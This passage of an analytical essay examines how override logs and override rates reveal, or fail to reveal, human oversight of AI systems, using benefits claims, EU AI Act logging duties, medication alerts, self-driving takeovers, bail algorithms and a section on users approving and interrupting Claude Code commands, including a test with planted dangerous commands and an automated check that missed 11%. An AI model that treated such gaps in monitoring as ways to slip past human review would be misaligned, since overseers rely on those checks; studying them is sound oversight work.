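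If the caseworker is ill for a week and signatures are required, claimants have to wait, which may itself do harm, but nobody receives a refusal that the caseworker hasn't read. Under the 48-hour rule, the refusals still go out on schedule, even though the caseworker hasn't read them.

A missing entry therefore means something different in each design. If the office requires signatures, it means nobody has decided the claim. Under the 48-hour rule, it means the refusal took effect, and there are at least three possible explanations: the caseworker read the file and agreed, read it and missed the error, or never opened it.

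Baum and Laux argue that watching and deliberately not intervening makes no causal difference to the individual result. They still consider it a large part of effective oversight, because the person would have stopped a bad output. A log of interventions doesn't record what someone would have done, so the council would have to record other events, such as when the software notified the caseworker, whether the caseworker opened the file, and when the 48 hours ran out.

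If the software treats an unsigned refusal as approved after five days, the refusal can take effect without a signature. An entry that reads "approved" should therefore show whether a person approved the refusal or the five days ran out.

A person can override an output until it takes effect, however long that takes. A supervisor who reads Monday's refusals on Friday can still override them if the letters go out on Saturday. If the letters went out on Monday, the supervisor can only reopen those claims or change how the system handles later ones.

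### Hard cases

An employer has to decide what an AI system is recommending before it can log overrides meaningfully. For example, a hiring manager might receive 200 applications that the system has ranked from best to worst, read only the top ten, and appoint the person in third place. This is an override if the system was recommending the top-ranked applicant, but not if it was recommending that the manager choose from the top ten.

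The 190 unopened applications are harder to classify. Baum and Laux note that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process. Nobody gets the job unless the manager acts, so the manager is a gate for the appointment. But the 190 are excluded unless the manager scrolls down, so for them the manager is at best a switch. Logging them as "not opened" would be accurate, whereas logging each as "recommendation accepted" would record 190 decisions that nobody made.

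A reviewer may also change the reasons but not the result. Suppose the system recommends refusing the rent claim because of the claimant's earnings. The caseworker discovers that the job has ended, but refuses because the claimant lives outside the council's area. The result is the same, so this isn't an override, but the correction matters to the claimant, who might otherwise waste an appeal proving that the job ended. A log of results alone would show only "refuse, refuse". To make such corrections visible, the council has to store the system's reason and the caseworker's reason separately.

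Rewriting half of an AI-drafted letter is editing rather than an override, because the draft usually doesn't recommend how to decide the claim. The amount of rewriting is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. A caseworker might replace 100 of a letter's 200 words to make it friendlier without affecting what the claimant does. Correcting the appeal deadline from 31 May to 13 May changes only one number, but could determine whether the claimant appeals in time. If the system drafts a decision that begins "We have refused your claim" and the caseworker changes it to an award, that is an override, even if only a few words change.

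When the system recommends an amount, the council has to decide how large a difference counts as an override. If the system recommends €80 a week and the caseworker awards €82, the council may regard the difference as rounding. It should store both figures, not just whether it counted the decision as an override, so that an auditor can apply a different threshold.

### What the AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act deal with logs and oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. None of the four expressly requires anyone to log overrides.

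- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override its output.
- Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months.
- Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

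The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Overrides are arguably relevant to all three, since a sudden rise in them may be the first sign of a fault. But a provider that logs only inputs and outputs could argue that it has complied with the article.

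The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm such a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but the logs don't have to record whether they confirmed or rejected it.

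The duty to keep logs leaves two further gaps. First, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duty covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If the caseworker enters the award in the council's ordinary case management software, the AI system's log may contain only the recommendation, and someone would have to match the two records claim by claim to find the overrides. Second, although the retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose, a council that keeps logs for only six months may have deleted the entry by the time a tribunal hears the appeal.

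Driouich and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus list the fields they consider mandatory in a log: the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Their list is more specific than Article 12 but has no field for what the operator decided or why. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* comes closer to what an inspector would need. It rejects the organisational chart as proof of oversight and calls for a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

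Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems are used to make or help make decisions about them, which the labelling rules do not. The claimant would therefore learn that a system had played a part, but not necessarily what it recommended or whether the caseworker agreed.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the four articles, along with the other high-risk rules, without changing their wording. The articles will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

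Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that started using a benefits system this year and didn't significantly redesign it could therefore have no duty under these articles for more than three and a half years.

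### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canadian federal departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that automate decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, its questions on procedural fairness cover audit trails, the reasons a system produces and the recourse process. In the questionnaire, departments report whether people can override the system's decisions and whether there is a process for logging overrides. A department can truthfully answer yes to both questions even if its log contains only a date and a tick.

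The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise Employment Insurance work rated it at the lowest impact level, at which decisions may be made without direct human involvement. An empty override log is to be expected where nobody reviews individual decisions.

In its 2023 guidance on AI and data protection, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office advised organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why. To do this, an organisation has to log acceptances as well as overrides, with the reasons for both.

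### A specimen entry

The table shows a possible full entry for the rent claim. It leaves out the case number and the caseworker's name. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer from the log without that field.

| Field | Specimen entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Eligibility model 4.2, income rules of 1 April | Which other claims did the same faulty version handle? |
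| Recommendation | Refuse: earnings above the limit | Did the caseworker depart from the system, and on what point? |
| Evidence shown | Claim form; payroll record for January to March; confidence "high" | Could the caseworker have spotted the error on the screen? |
| Time opened | 14 May, 10:42 | Did the caseworker open the file before deciding, and for how long? |
| Decision | Award, 14 May, 10:51 | What did the caseworker decide? |
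| Reason | Job ended in March; employer's letter of 28 March | What would someone else need to check to see if the caseworker was right? |
| Authority to change the result | May award without a second signature; decision open until 17:00 | Could the caseworker have reached a different result? |
| Later outcome | Independent check on 20 June: award correct | Did the override correct an error or create one? |

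Recording the system's version takes little effort and can help people who never complained. If the council finds that version 4.2 ignores the date a job ended, it can pull up every claim that version handled and reopen the wrong refusals. Without the version number, it would have to recheck every claim or guess which ones were affected. Driouich and colleagues count a log that doesn't link decisions to versions as a compliance gap, because nobody can use it to reproduce what the system did.

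The evidence shown to the reviewer is harder to record. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can show that the override took place, but it may not be able to show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, or whether intervention was possible at that moment. Phiri promotes a framework for recording such details and so has an interest in the problem, but the problem is real. If the caseworker's screen showed only a total for earnings, the missed end date was due more to the software than to the caseworker.

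A council that keeps old versions of its documents, screens and user permissions could often work out later what a caseworker saw. Royce Priem's reply to Phiri therefore goes a little too far in arguing that nobody can reconstruct what the clinician saw, or whether intervention was possible, unless something captured it at the time. It would usually be enough to record which version of each document was on display. Saving a picture of every screen would duplicate a lot of personal data.

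The reason field is useful only if the reason is specific. Another participant in the discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki, warns that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect. "Caseworker's discretion" would be just as vague, while "employer's letter of 28 March" identifies a document that a colleague can open. Many systems may require a reason only for overrides. Agreeing with the machine is then quicker than disagreeing, and the council has no explanation for any recommendation its staff accepted.

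The field for the later outcome has to start blank. Someone other than the caseworker should fill it in after an appeal or an independent check, without overwriting the original entry. For most claims it will stay blank, because most claimants don't appeal and the council can't recheck every file.

Of the eight fields, software can automatically fill in the version, the recommendation, the documents, the times and the formal permissions, so for each claim the caseworker only has to enter the decision and the reason.

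### Could the caseworker have intervened?

Designers are more likely to leave out the authority field than any other, because it describes what could have happened rather than what did. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why other entries cannot replace it. The paper is about AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions, but the argument applies equally to a benefits system.

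Janssen starts from the principle that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question only if the answer depends on what is in the record. Suppose two offices each have a log entry reading "refusal issued, 10:51, permitted". In the first office, the caseworker had the authority to award the benefit and had until five o'clock to do it. In the second, the software had locked the result before the caseworker opened the file. A human could have intervened only in the first office, but because the entries are identical, no method of reading them can distinguish the two cases.

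Janssen concludes from this that the record must classify events in the terms the legal question uses and must contain the relation on which the answer depends. To find out whether confidential data left an organisation, for instance, an investigator needs to know whether the data were confidential and whether the recipient was outside the organisation. A log entry showing only that someone sent a file isn't enough. To find out whether a human could intervene, the investigator needs to know what authority that person had at the time and whether there was a usable window in which to act.

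The criterion matters most for accepted recommendations, because an override that took effect already shows that the reviewer could change the result. It also matters for overrides if the log doesn't record whether they took effect. For example, a caseworker may click "award" a minute after the refusal has been sent.

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. Someone may fill in the authority field falsely, or the window may be open while the caseworker is too busy to use it. The field would also not record informal pressure. In the Polish employment service, a log of software permissions would have shown that advisers could override the algorithm, even in offices where managers discouraged overrides.

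One can object that the argument is close to a tautology, since Janssen defines a bare log as one without information about authority, and such a log can't be used to answer questions about authority. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the logs organisations use already contain that information. An inspector can also look beyond the log, for example at user permissions and the time the letters went out. The criterion is still useful because it shows what a log cannot establish by itself, and organisations often present the log without other evidence.

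Janssen has proposed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of experts in fields such as data protection and audit would receive the same cases and questions, including whether a human could have intervened. The first panel would see a bare action log, the second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would see a full record with both the connections and the legal categories. The experts could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial.

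The July 2026 report contains no results, and recruitment was still pending. Even if the panels did clearly better with the full record, that would be only modest evidence about practice, because the researchers would have built that record to contain the answers. Giving the panels logs from real organisations and counting how many questions they could answer would be more informative.

### Why an unaltered log can be uninformative

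Organisations sometimes respond to doubts about their logs by making the logs tamper-evident. A common method is to store in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so an auditor can detect the change.

The hashes guard against later changes to the log, such as a manager being tempted after a complaint to add a convincing reason to an entry that had none. But they don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded. Suppose an auditor checks 5,000 entries and finds every hash intact. If each entry reads "refuse, refuse" and the logging software filled in the name of whoever was logged in, the auditor still doesn't know whether the names are right or whether anyone read a file.

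Kainan and Hershman (2026) make the same point about digital signatures in *Agentic process evidence*, although their employer, the software company JFrog, has a commercial interest in signed records. As with the signed record in an image file, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. It also doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

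Kainan and Hershman propose a record format for code written by AI agents. Every record must name an owner who is accountable for the result, but naming a reviewer is optional. A record can therefore be complete, signed and unaltered without identifying anyone who checked the code. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer have the same email address.

Janssen predicts that logging more data will bring diminishing returns if the log leaves out the categories and relations that the open questions depend on. The council could record every click and mouse movement in the benefits office and still not know whether the caseworker was allowed to award the claim. It would learn more from two short items, the caseworker's permissions and the time the refusal became final.

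## What the override rate can and cannot show

The council can calculate an override rate from its override log. If the benefits system made 1,000 recommendations last month and caseworkers overrode 98 of them, the rate was 9.8%. The rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how well caseworkers check it, so it can't prove on its own that caseworkers think for themselves, if it is high, or that they approve everything, if it is low.

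### The formula

Suppose every claim ends in either an award or a refusal. Each recommendation is then right or wrong, and overriding a wrong one always produces the right result. Three quantities determine the override rate:

- *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- *d*, the error catch rate, or the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override;
- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of correct recommendations that caseworkers override.

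Overrides of wrong recommendations make up *e* × *d* of all cases, and overrides of correct ones make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. Therefore

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A decision can end up wrong because the caseworker missed the system's error or because the caseworker overrode a correct recommendation. Therefore

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the system's error rate *e* is 10%, it gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. A careful caseworker who catches 80% of these errors and overrides 2% of the 900 correct recommendations makes 80 + 18 = 98 overrides. The 20 missed errors and the 18 new ones leave 38 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the claims.

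Another caseworker overrides 98 claims at random without opening the files. About 10 of the overridden recommendations will be wrong and about 88 correct. That leaves about 90 missed errors and 88 new ones, or 178 in total, which is much worse than having no reviewer. Both caseworkers have an override rate of 9.8%. With 98 overrides, the total could be anywhere from 2 errors, if every override corrected a mistake, to 198, if none did.

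### Two reasons for a falling rate

If the number of overrides falls from 98 to about 36, the system may have improved, or the caseworker may have stopped paying attention.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | Overrides per 1,000 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, careful caseworker | 10% | 80% | 2% | 98 | 38 |
| Better system, same caseworker | 2% | 80% | 2% | 36 | 24 |
| Original system, less attentive caseworker | 10% | 20% | 1.73% | 36 | 96 |

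The less attentive caseworker leaves four times as many errors uncorrected as the careful one, who has the better system, but both have the same override rate.

Without review, the better system would have made only 20 errors, slightly fewer than the 24 left after the careful caseworker's review. Review reduces errors only if caseworkers correct more decisions than they spoil, which means that *e* × *d* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *f*. For this caseworker, that requires a system error rate above about 2.4%.

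The council might still want the review. The formula counts every error equally, but a family could lose its home over a wrong refusal, while a wrong award costs the council some money. Still, if a system improves a lot, its reviewers have to become more careful about overriding it.

### What the rate can still show

The override rate is more informative when combined with other evidence. If an independent check finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and caseworkers override only 3% of all recommendations, they catch at most 30% of the errors. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, *e*.

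A zero override rate is stronger evidence of weak oversight when the system is known to have made errors. Suppose the council knows that 20 of last month's recommendations were wrong, and caseworkers made no overrides. If they normally caught even 20% of errors, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 1%. But zero overrides in 1,000 simple claims with no known errors could just mean the system was right every time.

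A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate. With a steady rate of 9.8% and 1,000 claims a month, chance would typically move the monthly number of overrides by about nine in either direction. A fall from 98 to 90 is within that range, but a fall to 36 needs an explanation. The provider may have updated the system, the council may have received easier claims, or a manager may have told staff to stop overriding.

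Differences in override rates between reviewers can also be informative. If the council assigns claims at random, *e* should be about the same for everyone, so a large difference must come from *d* or *f*. The reviewer with more overrides isn't necessarily better. For example, one who catches 95% of errors but overrides 5% of correct recommendations would make 140 overrides and leave 50 errors, 12 more than the careful caseworker with 98 overrides. Override rates based on few claims are also unreliable. A reviewer with a true rate of 9.8% who decides 50 claims could easily override as few as one or as many as nine.

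### Medication alerts

Hospitals have some of the best data on overrides. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of a dose that is too high, an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Many of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor's choice is similar to the caseworker's.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. These rates are less alarming if many of the alerts were poor. Depending on the study, clinicians who checked the overrides considered between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Inappropriate overrides do seem dangerous, since all five studies that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after such overrides.

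The share of overrides that are appropriate can differ widely even when override rates are similar. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, American primary care providers overrode 60% of alerts about drug interactions. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 providers with the highest override rates and considered 68.2% appropriate. Another study in the review by Poly and colleagues found almost the same override rate for drug interactions, 60.2%, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Both studies used data from 2009 to 2011, so different definitions of "appropriate" may explain the gap as much as differences between the doctors do.

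The share of overrides that are appropriate also differs from the error catch rate. The less attentive caseworker in the table made 36 overrides, of which 20 (56%) were right, but missed 80 of 100 errors, a catch rate of 20%. To calculate the catch rate, researchers also have to examine the recommendations that people accepted, and many studies of medication alerts don't do this.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul.

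| | Doctor overrode | Doctor complied | Response unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Alert was appropriate | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |

If the unclear responses count as not overridden, *e* is 354/382 (93%), *d* is 340/354 (96%) and *f* is 15/28 (54%). The formula gives an override rate of 355/382, or 92.9%. Doctors rejected almost all of the bad alerts, but they also rejected more than half of the good ones. They made between 23 and 29 wrong responses, depending on how the unclear cases are counted, compared with 28 if they had ignored every alert. So these alerts and the doctors' responses to them may have achieved almost nothing, though a much better result could have produced the same override rate.

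The figures are rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were appropriate (a kappa of 0.47) and less on the doctors' responses (0.28). The sample also came from 20 kinds of alert that doctors frequently overrode, so the hospital's other alerts may have been more useful.

The study also found that the log missed many overrides. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, because the doctor had dropped the order. Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours, and by that standard at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. An earlier study at the hospital, which used only the log, had reported an override rate of 61.9%. The benefits office's log could also miss overrides if caseworkers accept a refusal and then open a new claim for the same person.

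Very high override rates are especially hard to interpret. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug at some point, so many of the alerts were probably false alarms. But the paper also raises the possibility that prescribers had got used to dismissing the alerts.

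Two comparisons make it more plausible that prescribers were dismissing alerts automatically. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when no earlier use was recorded. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. If they had been weighing each alert, these differences would probably have been larger, unless nearly all the alerts in every group were false alarms. The recorded reasons don't show whether prescribers considered the alerts. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

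Override rates differ between prescribers. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency department residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how ill the patients were. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can be risky for people with weak kidneys, the 25 most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of alerts and a comparison group 78.9%. The frequent overriders' decisions were slightly less likely to be appropriate. A hospital could reasonably check them first, but reviewers considered only 29.4% of all the sampled overrides appropriate, so inappropriate overrides were not confined to a few people.

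The override rate also depends on the software's design. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital used the three levels for different kinds of problem, so design doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital that turned its reminders into mandatory alerts could probably cut its override rate without anyone's judgement improving.

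### Takeovers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when something goes wrong. From 2014, California required these companies to report these takeovers, called "disengagements", every year. The term covered both failures of the technology and situations where safety required the driver to take control, so the software initiated some takeovers and the driver initiated others.

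People usually express the result as miles per takeover, which is harder to interpret than an override rate because it measures takeovers against distance instead of decisions. Nobody counts how many of the car's decisions were wrong, so the reports can't be used to calculate *e*, *d* or *f*. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* lists the figures for three companies in the 2025 reports.

| Company | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
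|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro had managed 2,044 miles per takeover the year before. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treats the two-thirds drop as evidence that Nuro's technology isn't ready. That may be right, but Nuro could also have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the rate reflects both the system's behaviour and the test conditions. The drop is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, but it doesn't show the cause by itself.

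Comparing companies by this measure, which makes Zoox's cars look three times as good as Waymo's, is even riskier. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design the reports for such comparisons. The reports leave out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and all driving under commercial deployment permits. They also don't show whether a company with no takeovers has excellent cars or ran no tests. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026).

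Even a single company's trend can mislead. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), which calls disengagements "a messy statistic", gives Waymo's figure at the time as 11,000 miles per takeover. The 2025 figure is less than twice as high, although Waymo had by then grown into a driverless taxi service with more than a million passenger trips a month in California. This may be because Waymo now uses safety drivers mainly where its software is still weak.

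*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that people's ability to supervise self-driving cars varies in complex ways as the technology develops, so takeovers per mile are not an indicator of safety. A safety driver who hasn't had to intervene for months may notice a problem too late, and the takeover that should have happened will be missing from the report. The paper also warns that the measure gives companies an incentive to improve the number instead of safety. A company could lower its rate by testing on empty roads.

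California first tried to fix the measure. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories. Companies would have had to include takeovers that a simulation later showed to be unnecessary, which are false overrides in the formula. This requirement suggests that some companies had been using their own criteria to leave them out.

California's DMV then abolished disengagement reports under new rules that the state adopted on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. Companies now have to report system failures, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard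 braking during tests.

Hard braking is the clearest improvement because it has a physical definition, so no one has to decide whether a person should have intervened. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The new reports on system failures still depend partly on human judgement. They include a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degraded performance, and companies may disagree about whether a bad driving decision by working software counts.

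A system with a good takeover record can still have a serious fault. Waymo's miles per takeover improved between 2024 and 2025. But on 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An average over millions of miles can hide a fault that appears in only one situation, and these cars had no safety driver to take over.

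### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, so the override rate is 3%, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

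Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click without looking. The rate alone can't establish this, since most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. The gap between commands and plans suggests that people are willing to disagree when asked something worth thinking about. But a developer may reject a good plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

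The 97% also covers only the requests users still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If users silence the requests they consider safe, the remaining ones will be riskier on average, and the approval rate could fall without anyone becoming more careful. A council that stopped sending simple claims to caseworkers would see the same effect.

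Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to measure how often people catch dangerous commands, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with real projects. The comparison also needs the automated check's false override rate, which Anthropic doesn't give, because the check could be blocking many harmless commands too. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

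The experiment helps show how little the approval rate depends on catching rare errors. Suppose 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous and users reject 3% of all requests. In a million requests, users who catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands would stop 136. If they caught 89%, they would stop 890. But if they treated harmless commands as before, their total rejections would rise only from 30,000 to 30,754, and the approval rate would fall from 97.0% to 96.9%. The change is small because, when errors are rare, nearly all overrides are false overrides or matters of preference.

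Users can supervise an agent by approving its actions or by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of Claude Code's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. Experienced users therefore appear to supervise less if judged only by approvals, but more if judged only by interruptions.

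In Baum and Laux's terms, these users seem to be moving from gate to switch. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that users who approve each step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have less need to interrupt it.

Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

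Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. A better system is a more likely explanation than less attentive staff, because Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. That doesn't rule out that staff were also missing more errors on easier tasks, where they may have stopped looking for them.

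## Whether overrides improve decisions

The benefits office can find out whether an override was right by having someone decide the claim again, because the employer can still confirm months later whether the claimant's job ended in March. Many other decisions depend on what a person will do in the future, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out what the person would have done.

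Bail is the standard example. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must await trial in jail, often with the help of a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. If the judge overrides a recommendation to release, the defendant stays in jail and can't miss a court date, so nobody can learn whether they would have turned up if released. The log's field for the later outcome will stay blank even if the court keeps careful records.

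### The missing outcome

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the "selective label" problem. Employers have it too, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

Filling the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score can make judges' decisions to detain look worse than they were. Judges see things that the system doesn't, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If they detain people partly for such reasons, the detained defendants may be riskier than the released ones with the same score.

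Observed outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a judge releases ten defendants whom the system recommended detaining, and the system correctly estimated that each had a 30% risk of missing court. About seven will still turn up, so one defendant's return is weak evidence that the override was right.

### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases from a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm used information such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. It recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

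One can hardly judge the quality of these overrides from court records alone. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all detained defendants would have behaved well if released or that all would have behaved badly. The researchers narrowed this range in three steps.

1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. This sets aside differences in leniency, because a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will do just as well as the algorithm at that stricter rate.
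2. They estimated how the algorithm's 80% would have behaved, including those whom judges had detained. Judges worked in shifts, so it was almost random which judge a defendant got, and each judge saw similar defendants on average. The researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates for low-scoring defendants against the share of those defendants they released. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if a judge had released all of them.
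3. They repeated the estimate for other score limits, to cover every judge's release rate, and allowed for the role of chance in each judge's results.

The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and their estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them commit misconduct. If the judge had released the 800 defendants the algorithm recommended, about 110 would have committed misconduct, so the judge's choice of whom to release added about 18.

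On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, and the abstract of the version published in 2025 repeats the 90% and 10% figures.

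All of these judges saw the algorithm's advice, so the study can't show whether the advice made their decisions better or worse. It also counts defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail the judge set, so in some overrides the judge may have misjudged the defendant's savings rather than the risk.

### Similar override rates, different results

Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did, so a court could not have told strong judges from weak ones by their override rates alone. Both groups also made their overrides at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used.

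The differences between judges seem to reflect skill, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise). But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones were skilled, so the researchers defined their "high-skill" group broadly, including every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not significantly predict who was in this group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

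The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more likely than the stronger judges to release defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated news. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

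The reasons in an override log are more useful than the override rate. If a judge often gives "lives out of state" as the reason for detaining someone, the court can check whether released defendants from other states miss more court dates than others do.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) suggests randomly assigning college advisers to students, to separate the adviser's effect from the algorithm's, and recording both what the algorithm produced and how the adviser used it. A council that assigns claims at random could use the same method.

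### A trial with and without the recommendation

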